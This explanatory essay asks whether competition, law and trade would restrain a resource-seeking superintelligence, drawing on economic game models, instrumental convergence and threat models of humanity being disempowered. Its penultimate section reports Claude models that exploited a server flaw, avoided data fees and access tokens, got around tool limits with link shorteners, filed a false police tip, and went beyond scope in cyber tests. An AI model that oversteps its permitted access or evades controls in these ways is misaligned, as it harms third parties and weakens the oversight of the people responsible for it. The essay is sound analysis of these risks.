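# Would market competition constrain a superintelligent AI that acquires resources lawfully?

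## The argument and the comparison with firms

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of copies acting together, that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive and economic tasks. Writers on AI risk have argued since the 2000s that such a system would try to gather money, computing power, energy, land and materials whatever its final purpose, and that humanity might lose control of its future in the process. Some economists answer that ambitious firms already gather resources. They argue that a law-abiding firm can do so only by selling what customers want, with money that investors choose to provide, while other firms compete for its business. They expect the same pressures to constrain a superintelligence, a view referred to here as the competition argument.

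The competition argument is appealing because it does not depend on engineers giving an AI exactly the goals they intend. AI researchers struggle to do this, and they call the difficulty the alignment problem. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) likens it to the incomplete contracts that economists study. Just as an employer cannot write down what a worker should do in every case, a designer cannot write down a reward that covers every case, so nobody can be sure what a capable AI is optimising. If the competition argument holds, people could live with that uncertainty, because an AI with peculiar goals would still be paid only for work that somebody wanted.

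The argument is scattered over several authors. Put together, it runs like this:

1. A superintelligence has goals that more resources would help it to reach, so it tries to acquire resources.
2. The law punishes theft, fraud and force heavily enough that the AI does better by avoiding them.
3. Voluntary exchange is then the only way left to acquire resources. The AI must sell, work, borrow or invest.
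4. People enter an exchange only if they prefer it to their other options, so the AI must offer customers a good deal and investors a good return.
5. Other AIs of similar ability can make competing offers. If one AI earns more than it needs to stay in business (economists call the excess rent), rivals undercut it and the excess passes to customers.
6. Therefore no single AI becomes dominant.

### From retirement abroad to lawful capitalism

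Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, put forward the core of this argument in 2009. He had asked some students what kind of robots they wanted in the future, and most wanted feeble ones that would stay beneath them. Experts at a workshop wanted robots with the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed what matters, and compared the choice with having to move to another country. A sensible emigrant looks for a place where skills earn a good wage, goods are cheap and robbers are rare, rather than looking for a nation of weaklings or studying surveys of what the inhabitants believe. He concluded that as long as robots are only somewhat more able than people, people should want capable robots that obey the law, because those make the best trading partners.

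Later, when robots are far more capable than humans, people have hardly any skills left to sell. Hanson compared this period to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree abroad can live comfortably among strangers with odd tastes, as long as prices stay low and nobody seizes the pension.

The argument depends mostly on that proviso. Hanson hoped that robots would keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protected human property, so that they could not easily drop the protection for humans and keep the law for themselves. *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI*, a reply to Hanson, accepts that progress might be gradual and shared among many organisations, but questions how long the protection would last. It argues that keeping people alive would become a less and less profitable use of resources, and notes that farming civilisations displaced nomadic ones by force. A second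 weakness of the retirement comparison is that it assumes people have a pension. Someone who owns nothing when wages collapse gains little from secure property.

The 2009 version relies on law and trade, and rivalry among AIs plays almost no part in it. Rivalry is central to Hanson's 2023 essay for Quillette, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, in which he predicts that the arrival of advanced AI will look like "lawful capitalism" and that change will be rapid but mostly gradual. He expects many organisations to supply many AIs, and the best AI in each field to have many similarly able competitors. In his account, law and competition push each supplier to make its systems behave civilly and give customers more of what they want. Makers and customers roughly choose the values that show in an AI's behaviour, and they suffer most of the harm when a system goes wrong, so they have reason to test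 it. Hanson allows that firms sometimes pollute, or cheat customers in ways the customers cannot see, but he thinks such cases are rare. The worst failures would resemble a military coup or a manager stealing from a firm's owners. For failures that might hurt outsiders more than the organisation responsible, Hanson would extend liability law, perhaps with compulsory insurance.

Hanson expects many similarly able competitors because of the history of technology. Most innovation has come in small steps, and even during the industrial revolution a single breakthrough seldom changed everything. For one AI to far surpass all others, its makers would need an unusually large advance that improved nearly every ability at once, and they would have to keep it secret. Each of these is uncommon, and Hanson puts the chance of the whole scenario far below one percent.

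Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superintelligence would kill everyone, dispute this in the book's online supplement. There, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* describes two scenarios. In the first, a single AI dominates its potential competitors through a first-mover advantage. In the second, several comparable AIs build a joint successor to pursue a combination of their goals, or fuse their minds to avoid the losses from competing. Hanson's historical record is relevant to the first scenario but much less relevant to the second, because human inventors and firms have never been able to fuse their minds.

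In *Of Homo Economicus and Superintelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans points out that the long-standing criticism of economists for modelling people as perfectly rational loses its force when the agents are superintelligent. He assumes that controlling anything takes physical resources, that agents want different things, and that even superintelligences have limits. From these assumptions, he uses economic theory to derive an equilibrium in which superintelligences constrain one another. Gans calls coexistence likely, "maybe not happy co-existence", and observes that a similar equilibrium did not help horses, which could not own property. He proposes securing human property and barring AIs from owning physical things. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose nearly the opposite. They would let AIs make contracts,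 hold property and sue for damages, as corporations can, so that AIs would have something to lose if trade gave way to violence. They add that such rights are no panacea. The disagreement matters for the competition argument because wealth would be distributed very differently if AIs could own assets than if only their human owners could, even if prices were the same.

### Why almost any goal calls for resources

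Resources are useful for many different goals. A novelist and an orchid breeder may share no interests, but both could use more money, the novelist for time to write and the breeder for greenhouses. Even a system whose only task is to keep one museum clock accurate could do it more reliably with spare parts, a second power supply, better sensors and a guard on the door. The gains shrink with each purchase, but it is not clear that they ever reach zero.

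Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, made this point about AI systems with harmless goals. Omohundro's later piece, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), applies it to a robot that wants only to win games of chess against good players. The robot needs computing power to search for moves, and it would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. It therefore acquires a subgoal of getting both, and its chess goal gives it no reason to avoid breaking into computers or robbing banks. Omohundro lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways of getting resources from others, and recommends giving AI systems cooperative goals and having a legal system able to restrain those without them. The competition argument is that market competition would rule out every method on this list except trade.

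Philosophers use the term instrumental convergence for the general claim that some subgoals are useful for a very wide range of final goals, so an observer can predict them without knowing what the agent ultimately wants. How far this prediction reaches is disputed. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests the claim with a mathematical model. In the model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events, and its preferences are drawn at random in a way that favours no outcome in advance. A position gives the agent more power if it makes a larger set of lotteries available, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. If one position offers everything another offers and more, the agent is at least as likely to choose it as the other. Extra money comes close to this case, since its owner can always leave it unspent.

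Many pairs of positions cannot be ranked this way, however. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally probable. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome will prefer the first position. An agent that only wants to achieve one outcome will prefer the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9. We therefore can't say which position gives more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour, without knowing something about the agent's preferences.

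Tarsney finds that the prediction is much firmer when an agent could gain near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain. Nearly every agent in the model is attracted to such power unless it already expects to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to try for it. Instrumental convergence predicts relatively little in a world of many powerful parties, where no one can hope for such control. Rivals are supposed to compete away an AI's profits, but their presence also keeps total control out of reach and so weakens the AI's motive to try for it. If rivals fell far behind, both restraints would fail.

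Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical, and argues that the usual defences of instrumental convergence do not show that an agent will pursue resources to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Showing that is much harder than showing that resources would help the agent, or even that it will pursue them. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of escaping, because the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law matter too. This dispute matters less to the competition argument than it may seem to, because the argument's first premise needs only an AI that pursues resources to some degree. Its defenders also want it to cover AIs both with and without scruples, and they rely on the threat of punishment to deter those without. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial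 Superintelligence*, goes further and argues that self-interest alone could moderate an acquisitive superintelligence.

### Three kinds of power

"Dominant" in the argument's conclusion can refer to at least three things: market power, wealth share and political power. Market power is the ability to keep a price above the cost of producing one more unit without losing all customers. Competition agencies use nearly the same idea. A training module from the International Competition Network (2019) describes market power as the ability to price profitably above the competitive level. Wealth share is the fraction of all assets one actor or group owns. Political power is the ability to shape laws and their enforcement.

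In a remote town, market power, wealth and political power can belong to different people. The owner of the only petrol station charges well above cost, because the next station is an hour's drive away, but sells so little fuel that the business barely supports a family. The richest resident owns a third of the surrounding farmland and grows wheat. If this farmer asks a penny more than the going price, buyers go elsewhere, so the farmer's fortune brings no power over prices. A retired teacher who rents a small flat chairs the planning committee, which decides whether a second petrol station may open.

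A second station would end the first one's high prices but leave the farmer as rich as before. Whether the second station opens depends on the teacher.

The premise about rivals undercutting one another concerns prices and profits, so it bears directly on market power, but it does not imply that wealth stays spread out. According to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* (2026), the richest 0.001% of people, fewer than 60,000 individuals, own three times as much as the poorer half of humanity. Some of that wealth surely came from market power, but owners can also accumulate wealth in competitive markets by saving the ordinary return on their assets. Hanson accepts in the Quillette essay that AIs might gradually gain a larger share of wealth, for instance by being more patient than humans. As for political power, the competition argument assumes that the law stays fixed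 and that someone enforces it, so its premises do not cover an actor able to change the law.

### Does the same reasoning condemn corporations?

Companies are the most familiar evidence for the competition argument. They pursue goals that nobody would choose for humanity as a whole and command far more resources than any individual, yet people mostly live alongside them. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, uses this to object to the usual case for catastrophe. She restates that case almost line by line, replacing "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations tend to be goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour is profitable. Their goals are hard to specify well, and "maximise revenue" would be disastrous if a firm pursued it without limit. They can do things that no individual can. The argument therefore implies that corporations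 will seize the future and ruin it. Since hardly anyone believes this, Grace concludes that the argument "proves too much".

One can reply that companies consist of people who rein them in, or that companies are not clever or single-minded enough to be dangerous. Grace answers that these may be good reasons, but anyone making the argument about AI must then state them and show that they do not apply to AI. This seems logically right. It shows a gap in the case for catastrophe but does not show that AI would be safe, and Grace still regards existential risk from AI as a reasonable concern.

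Grace also imagines a benign future in which some AI systems try to maximise Amazon's market share "within broad legality". People buy astonishing amounts from Amazon and sometimes wonder whether they buy too much, but the systems don't kill everyone, because that is never the best way to increase sales. The example is still awkward for the competition argument, because a single firm has become enormous without breaking the law.

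Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, is the fullest attempt to fill the gap Grace identifies, though it predates the objection. It argues that whether a company is superhuman at a task depends on how well the work can be split among many people. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because that work splits well. Choosing moves in Go is much harder to divide. If a company the size of Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it could have fielded its strongest player, but it would have played little above that person's level and would have lost to the world champion. Similarly, Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against a large public team billed as "the World".

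Hanson, in Quillette, calls large organisations "superintelligent" because they accomplish cognitive tasks far beyond any individual. By Arbital's test, this holds for building airliners but not for playing Go. Strategy, which means choosing what to do next against opponents who are also choosing, looks more like Go. Arbital notes that companies often behave less cleverly than their smartest employee, and sometimes less cleverly than their chief executive. If so, the companies people have long coexisted with were weak at strategy, the ability that would make a superintelligence hard to contain.

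The Arbital article also explains what restrains a company, and its explanation partly supports the economists. Some of the restraint comes from inside the company, from employees with consciences and executives who fear prison. The rest comes from outside, from other companies of equal size, larger alliances, governments, public opinion and trading partners the company cannot do without. A company run by AIs would lose most of the internal restraint, but it would keep the external restraint if its rivals and regulators had AIs of similar ability. Hanson expects that they would, while the Arbital article expresses doubt.

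### What changes when the staff are AIs

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, with help from the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes a company with no human workers or managers in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He thinks the description has only a 25% chance of being roughly right, but its mechanisms are specific enough to examine.

An AI firm's first advantage over a human firm is that it can copy its workers. It can run as many copies of a brilliant engineer as its computers allow, each with the original's skill and judgement, and spread the cost of training over all of them. It can also copy whole teams that have worked well together. The writer Gwern Branwen, whom Patel quotes, asks why the best corporations have not cloned themselves and taken over every industry, and answers that they cannot replicate because they are made up of people rather than interchangeable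 parts. If that is what has limited the spread of good companies, an AI firm would escape the limit. Copies could also share what they learn without losing information in meetings and memos. An AI running Google might absorb every customer conversation and engineering decision directly, whereas the company's human chief executive relies on filtered reports.

A superintelligent AI could also differ from a firm in speed. Hiring a thousand people does not make any of them think faster, so a company, its competitors and the officials who supervise it all work at about the same pace. Arbital stresses that an AI could think and act before people, or companies of people, had time to react. Competition might still work between two equally fast AI firms, but a court that takes three years to hear a case would be less able to keep up.

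AIs and firms also differ in lifespan. Employees take years or decades to train, and much of what they know is lost when they retire. Companies can outlive their founders, but Branwen suggests that they also age, because each generation of staff reproduces the old culture imperfectly. A trained AI can stay in service or in storage for as long as someone maintains the hardware, and it can retain its knowledge of how the firm succeeded.

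The last difference is in how likely staff are to refuse to commit a crime. Arbital argues that a serious crime is rarely in the interest of both a company and its staff. If murdering a competitor's chief executive would raise profits, the shareholders would collect most of the gain, while the employees who arranged the killing would risk prison. Human employees can also refuse an order, resign or go to the police. Copies of one AI may share a single goal and have no private life to protect. Their makers could train them to refuse illegal orders, and every copy might then refuse, but a flaw in that training would also affect every copy. Patel expects conflicts of interest to disappear among the AI staff but to grow worse between them and the shareholders, who would know almost nothing about what the firm was doing.

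A company can become like this gradually. *Ascended Economy?*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes a battery maker that replaces its inventor with an algorithm, then its workers with robots, and finally its chief executive with a superintelligent program. Each replacement raises profits, so investors have reason to approve it, but it also removes people who had purposes besides profit.

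## Why a powerful AI would keep to the law

An AI trained to respect property might obey the law without any threat. But the competition argument is also meant to cover AIs whose training went wrong, so its defenders need to explain why an AI indifferent to people would obey the law. That explanation has to be based on the consequences the AI expects from obeying or breaking it.

Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, uses four games to look for a reason a powerful AI would keep to the law. In each, an AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own, and it can either buy the zinc or take it. Thompson weakens the humans' position from one game to the next, and in two of the four the AI never buys anything.

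### When punishment is worth carrying out

In the opening game, the AI chooses whether to trade or steal, and the humans then choose whether to punish a theft. They could fine the AI, cap its electricity or computing power, cut its internet access, or keep a bond it had deposited as a guarantee of good behaviour. The AI gets S if it steals and escapes punishment, E if it trades, and −P if the humans punish it, where S > E > −P. The humans lose H if they leave a theft unpunished. If they punish it, they recover the zinc but lose C in doing so.

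Economists solve a game like this by working backwards from the last move. Once the AI has stolen, the humans compare C, the cost of punishing it, with H, the harm done by the theft. If C is smaller than H, they will punish, and the AI, foreseeing this, trades instead. If C is larger, they will let the theft go, and the AI, foreseeing that, can steal. Suppose a theft does 50 units of harm. The AI will trade if police and courts can recover the zinc for 20, but if recovery would cost 80, it can steal safely, however severe the legal penalty. Economists call a punishment credible if the punisher would find it worth carrying out once the offence has happened.

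Thompson accepts that humans might then tolerate some theft by AIs, just as societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much. A clever thief could exploit this by taking a little from each of a million people, none of whom would find it worth going to court. Bonds help because it costs almost nothing to keep money that the AI has already handed over.

Thompson assumes that humans always notice a theft. If they instead catch the AI only with probability p, it expects (1 − p)S − pP from stealing, and trade is better for it only when p exceeds (S − E)/(S + P). With S = 100, E = 40 and P = 200, the humans must catch more than one theft in five. Raising P to 500 lowers this threshold to one in ten. A heavier penalty can therefore make up for poor detection, but penalties beyond shutting an AI down are limited. If an AI were much better at hiding thefts than investigators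 were at finding them, even the largest available penalty might be too small.

Apart from any effect on prices, rival AIs working for the police or insurers could raise the chance of catching a thief and lower the cost of recovering the stolen goods. But they would need a reason to report the thief instead of asking for a share of the goods.

### Rival AIs and people who can leave

In the next game, the AI is strong enough to evade or undo any punishment. There are other, equally strong AIs, and each can take from the people in its own area but not from another AI. If the local AI takes everything, people can move part of their zinc production to another AI's area. The AI can also take only some of the zinc and leave enough for people to stay, which Thompson calls skimming.

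The game now repeats forever, and people move production away for good if the AI ever takes everything. Let S be what the AI gets in the period when it takes everything, s what it gets in each later period, and T what it gets in each period if it only skims.

The AI's choice depends on its discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much it values next period's gains against today's. A more patient AI has a δ nearer 1. Skimming forever is worth T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). Taking everything is worth S now plus s in every later period, or S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI therefore skims when

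T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ (1 − δ)S + δs, and rearranging gives Thompson's patience condition:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right-hand side is the extra amount the AI could grab today. The left-hand side is the drop in its takings from S to s after the grab, discounted by one period.

Suppose that taking everything yields 100 once, skimming yields 30 a period, and the AI gets only 10 a period after people have left. Skimming is worth at least as much as taking everything when the AI's discount factor, δ, is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. An AI with a δ of 0.8 values skimming at 150 and taking everything at 140, so it skims. At 0.7, the values are 100 and about 123, so it takes everything.

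The result holds only if people have somewhere better to go. Thompson assumes that the rival AI steals less than the local one, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. If every AI stole the same amount, people would gain nothing by leaving, so the threat to leave would not deter the local AI. People must also be able to take their livelihoods with them, which is easier for a programmer than for a mine owner.

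Even when the threat works, the AI still steals. Thompson ranks its payoffs S > T > s > E, with trade (E) last, so the AI never chooses to trade. Competition for residents holds down the rate of theft, much as competition between countries can hold down taxes. That is not enough for the competition argument, which rests on the assumption that an AI can acquire resources only through voluntary exchange.

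### A ruler with no rivals

Thompson then considers the case where people cannot leave, either because the AIs collude or because one AI is far stronger than the rest. The political economist Mancur Olson argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a territory has an "encompassing interest" in its prosperity, since a richer population yields more tax. Thompson applies this to a dominant AI, which can either tax people, leaving them enough to make further production worthwhile, or take everything, after which they have little reason to produce more than they need. If T now stands for the yearly tax and s for the yearly income after taking everything, the patience condition is the same as before.

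Thompson expects the AI to meet this condition because a digital mind has no natural lifespan, so most of its existence lies in the future. Thompson also warns against building AIs that care only about the near future, a proposal discussed by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, among others. Such an AI might be less inclined to seek power or resist shutdown, but if it did become powerful, it would have less reason to hold back.

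An acquisitive AI that expects to live a long time may still have a low discount factor, because it would also consider what it could do with the stolen zinc in the meantime. If its factories let it turn one unit of resources today into 1 + r units next year, then a unit next year is worth only 1/(1 + r) today. With yearly periods, a threshold of 0.78 corresponds to a return of about 29 percent. An AI that could double its resources every year would have a discount factor of 0.5, and it would take everything at once however long it expected to live.

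Insecurity has a similar effect. An AI with a discount factor of 0.95 that sees a one-in-five chance each year of losing its position to another AI will behave as though its discount factor were 0.76, just short of the threshold. Rivalry therefore restrains each AI by giving people somewhere to flee, but it also weakens the AI's reason for restraint by making it less certain of collecting next year's tax.

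A more serious problem is that Thompson assumes s is smaller than T, on the grounds that robbed people stop producing. In the table, S is 100, T is 30, and s varies.

| Yearly income after taking everything (s) | Lowest discount factor at which the AI taxes instead |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 30 or more | None |

When s reaches T, taking everything gives the AI more today and at least as much in every later year. The condition therefore requires a discount factor of at least 1, which no AI in the model has.

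Suppose people who run a mine can pay 30 a year in tax and still have a reason to work. If the AI could net 40 a year by running the mine with robots, it would do better by taking the mine. It could also use the land and energy that had supported the miners. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if enforcement, exit and patience all fail, but even a patient AI would take everything if it no longer needed human producers. The protection is weakest against the most capable AIs, where people would most want it.

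Thompson suggests that people might stay useful because an AI that is better than people at mining might still leave mining to them and spend its own time on something more valuable. The size of T − s depends on whether this is true.

Even where taxing people is the AI's best option, the outcomes that count as avoiding catastrophe include very different lives. A patient AI might commit to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, because people invest more when they expect to keep the proceeds. But Thompson says the same reasoning applies to enslavement. An AI that owned people's output would provide food, healthcare and education to the extent that these raised production, and someone who could no longer produce anything would have no claim to them.

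### Payment in advance

In the last game, the bleakest for the humans, a very strong AI has only one opportunity to take from people, so it has no interest in their future output. This could happen if many AIs had shaky claims to the same population. Even so, the AI may again trade with them. Thompson adapts the game from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in late precolonial west central Africa.

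This time the humans move first. If they produce a large surplus, the AI steals it. If they produce only what they need to live on, there is little to steal, and the AI must choose between ignoring them and paying them in advance to make more. Let I be the AI's payoff from ignoring them, E its payoff from a completed trade, and β its discount factor for the wait between payment and delivery. The AI pays in advance when β ≥ I/E. If a trade is worth 50 and ignoring people is worth 20, even a rather impatient AI with a β of 0.4 will pay. The humans then deliver, because otherwise the AI would take what little they had.

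Here the threat not to produce restrains the AI as the police did earlier, and trade that looks lawful emerges without any law. But I, the value to the AI of ignoring people, rises as the AI gets better at supplying itself. If I is 48, the AI pays only when β is at least 0.96, and otherwise people are left with subsistence. Even subsistence depends on the AI leaving them alone. Thompson assumes that robbing people who have almost nothing is worth less to the AI than spending its effort elsewhere, which would be false if they were living on land it wanted. The game also ends at delivery, so the AI can't take back whatever remains of its payment.

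Thompson also considers an AI that wants nothing people own but harms them as a by-product, for instance through pollution. People might pay it to pollute less, but it is hard to see what they could offer a fully self-sufficient AI.

### Giving an AI something to lose

The threat of punishment deters an AI only if it expects to be better off obeying. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that existing law gives an AI no reason to expect this. An AI is its developer's property. It owns nothing, cannot sue anyone, and has no time of its own to pursue goals its developer does not share. A developer that found a better-aligned replacement would have every reason to delete or retrain the old system. An AI that foresees this has little to fear from penalties for misconduct, because it expects to be deleted or retrained even if it obeys. In Thompson's opening game, this means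 that E is almost as low as −P.

Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game between humans and a misaligned AI. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack includes shutting the AI down or changing its goals, and an AI attack means permanently disempowering people. They choose these payoffs to illustrate the incentives:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
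| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. An attacker gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of 0 against a hostile one. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

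One might try to end it by giving AIs a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Humans could still make the AI work for them but would have to treat it less harshly. If this right moves 1,500 from humans to the AI in the case where humans exploit and the AI obeys, the payoffs above become 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for the humans. The AI then prefers obeying to rebelling, which would bring it 1,000, and the humans prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone.

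Salib and Goldstein show that this solution is fragile. If attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans have to give up 1,000 to keep the AI obedient, which leaves them with 2,999. They would get 3,000 by leaving the AI alone, so an AI that expects them to do that will attack. Humans might also withdraw the right later, since every improvement in the AI's treatment leaves them with less. If they expect AIs to grow stronger, they also have a reason to attack early.

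Salib and Goldstein therefore favour rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. They begin with an ordinary sale. If the buyer can take the goods without paying, and the seller can take the money without delivering, each does better by cheating, so no sale takes place. If a court will make a cheat pay damages, neither has a reason to cheat, and both gain from the sale. No court could enforce a peace treaty between humans and AIs, because a successful attack would leave nobody to bring a case. But courts could enforce millions of small exchanges, such as computing power in return for a cancer drug, and each would add to what both sides would lose in a war.

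Suppose peace is worth 3,000 to each side, as before, and trade adds another 100 every period. With a discount factor of 0.95, the stream of trades is worth 100/(1 − 0.95), or 2,000. Peace is then worth 5,000, the same as a surprise attack, so any further gain from trade would make peace the better choice.

Even with trade, mutual attack remains an equilibrium alongside peace, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting. For peace to hold, each side has to trust that the other also sees the value of trade. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law helps by giving everyone the same expectation of how others will behave.

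Salib and Goldstein's argument applies mainly to AIs of what they call moderate power, roughly human-level with wide margins on both sides. These AIs could do great damage but would run a real risk in a war. Some stronger systems might face no such risk and need nothing from people. Salib and Goldstein think that even a superintelligence might fall short of that level if human work still had some value to it. Whether their argument covers superintelligence therefore depends on the value of human work to the AI, as does the gap between T and s in Thompson's third game. Their model treats all AIs as a single player, so rivalry among AIs has no effect in it. They leave open how to count copies as separate individuals, which any court handling AI property would have to decide.

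### Would robbing humans frighten other owners?

Hanson hopes that AIs would share one property law with humans, which could protect people even if they were not useful. If a group of AIs seized human property, other owners, including other AIs, would wonder whether they were next. They might hide assets, cut long-term investment or spend more on defence. An AI that wanted a flourishing economy would therefore leave human property alone so that other owners felt secure in theirs.

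This argument protects a small human holding much better than a large one, so it is weakest early on, when people still own most things. Suppose humans own a third of all wealth and AIs own the rest. Seizing that third would leave the AIs worse off only if the resulting panic destroyed more than half of what they already owned. If humans owned 2 percent, a loss of just over 2 percent of the AIs' own wealth would be enough.

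In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject even the premise that other owners would panic. Nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that the farmer will rob the neighbours. They argue that AIs could likewise respect each other's property and ignore ours without inconsistency. The AIs would all be better off than if humans, who think slowly, owned nearly everything on Earth.

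Yudkowsky and Soares also give a technical reason to expect that AIs could go on trusting a partner that robbed humans. AIs might be able to inspect one another's minds to check whether a partner could be trusted. If that proved too hard, they might redesign themselves to be easier to read, or jointly build a third AI to represent them both. Humans could do none of this, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. An AI that could verify that its partner would never rob another AI would have no reason for alarm if the partner robbed a human.

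People have drawn such lines even without being able to read minds. When Edward I expelled the Jews from England in 1290 and took over their houses and the debts owed to them, Christian landowners did not conclude that their own estates were in danger, and many welcomed the expulsion. What other owners infer from a seizure depends on whether they think they belong to the same class as the victims.

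AIs might find it harder to ignore human property rights than people find it to ignore a hen's claim to its eggs, because human and AI property would probably be mixed together. For example, a pension fund might own shares in a company that leases computers to an AI, which has borrowed from a bank with human depositors. Cancelling every human claim would therefore also disrupt many contracts between AIs, whereas no contracts depend on the hen's claim. It is unclear how long this would protect people, because AIs could untangle the claims gradually if they thought it worth the trouble.

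The other reason is that AIs would differ in power. If owners could keep their property only while they could defend it, an older AI would have to expect newer models to rob it one day too. It would therefore have an interest in a rule that protected all weaker owners, including humans. This would protect humans only if the older AIs were strong enough to uphold the rule while they still had influence, and if they rejected a separate guarantee that covered only AIs.

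Yudkowsky and Soares compare human ownership in a world of superintelligences to a city whose laws put mice in charge. The mice own most of the property and make decisions by running across a board with options written on it, and the human inhabitants must obey. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the humans to end up with nearly all the power, though nobody can predict how or when. The comparison is persuasive about owners who have no capable allies. But young children and people with dementia also own property that more capable relatives would like to have, and many of them keep it because other capable adults enforce the law on their behalf. Humans would need some of the AIs to do the same for them, and to keep doing it even once the law could be lawfully changed.

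### What Claude did on real websites

All of this is theory about systems that do not yet exist, but there is some evidence of how current AI systems treat restrictions that block a goal. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got past tokens or fees that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it was confident it could control its agents.

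Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a form to Philadelphia police with a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It had been assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

The cases involving fees come closest to Thompson's choice between buying zinc and taking it. Claude needed data that had a price, and it found a way to avoid paying. It did this because the restriction was in the way of a task someone had given it, not to build up a fortune. The cases therefore support Omohundro's point that an ordinary goal contains no reason to respect other people's property, but they are much weaker evidence about whether an AI would seek resources on its own account.

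Anthropic regards these cases as much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported earlier in the year. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and it ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Because the task was a cyberattack, the result doesn't show how often a model would break rules in ordinary commercial work.

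Confusion about what was real does not seem to fully explain such incidents. In its September assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic tested this explanation by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. However, the models stuck to the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and did not coordinate with other agents or conceal what they had done. Their behavior fell well short of a plan to acquire resources by crime.

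These incidents do not show whether punishment would deter a superintelligence. Claude owned nothing that a court could take, and there is no sign that it was weighing a penalty against a gain. Capability alone does not determine whether a more advanced system would better understand which actions are off limits or just be better at getting around the limits.

The incidents are somewhat more informative about detection. Nearly three months passed between the false tip on 18 July and Anthropic's report on 9 October, though some of that time may have been spent investigating the case and notifying the agencies. If such cases come to light slowly even when a system does nothing to hide them, the chance of catching a superintelligence that hides its thefts could be very low, and the penalty would have to be higher to deter it.

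## How customers and investors steer an AI firm

If enforcement works, an AI firm can get resources only from people who agree to provide them. Its money then comes from customers, who pay for what it sells, and investors, who fund what it plans to build. According to the competition argument, the firm will stay useful to people, whatever its AI's ultimate goals, because either group can refuse to give it money.

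If a firm's AI translates contracts and a customer can get an equally good translation elsewhere for $60, the customer will pay the firm at most $60, even if having no translation would cost far more. To earn more, the firm has to offer something customers prefer, such as a faster translation or one that points out risky clauses. Even if the AI's only goal were to keep a museum clock accurate, it would still have to translate well to pay for spare parts.

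Investors apply a similar test before the firm has anything to sell. If the firm has $2 million and wants a $10 million data centre, it must raise the other $8 million from investors. Those who can earn 8 percent elsewhere will want $640,000 a year, plus something for the risk. The firm can promise that return only if it expects customers to pay for what the data centre produces, so it could not raise money for a project with no expected customers.

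Customers and investors can steer an AI firm without knowing the AI's goals, but only if they can recognise what they are getting and the firm needs their money.

### An owned AI and a competing one

The essay *Malthusian Competition (not as bad as it seems)* makes the boldest claim for this kind of control. It compares two otherwise identical AIs. A human owns one and has programmed it to carry out the owner's wishes as perfectly as possible. Nobody owns the other, which competes with equally able AIs to sell its services to humans, who own all the capital. The essay concludes that there is no meaningful difference between the two, so owning an AI makes it no safer than competition would.

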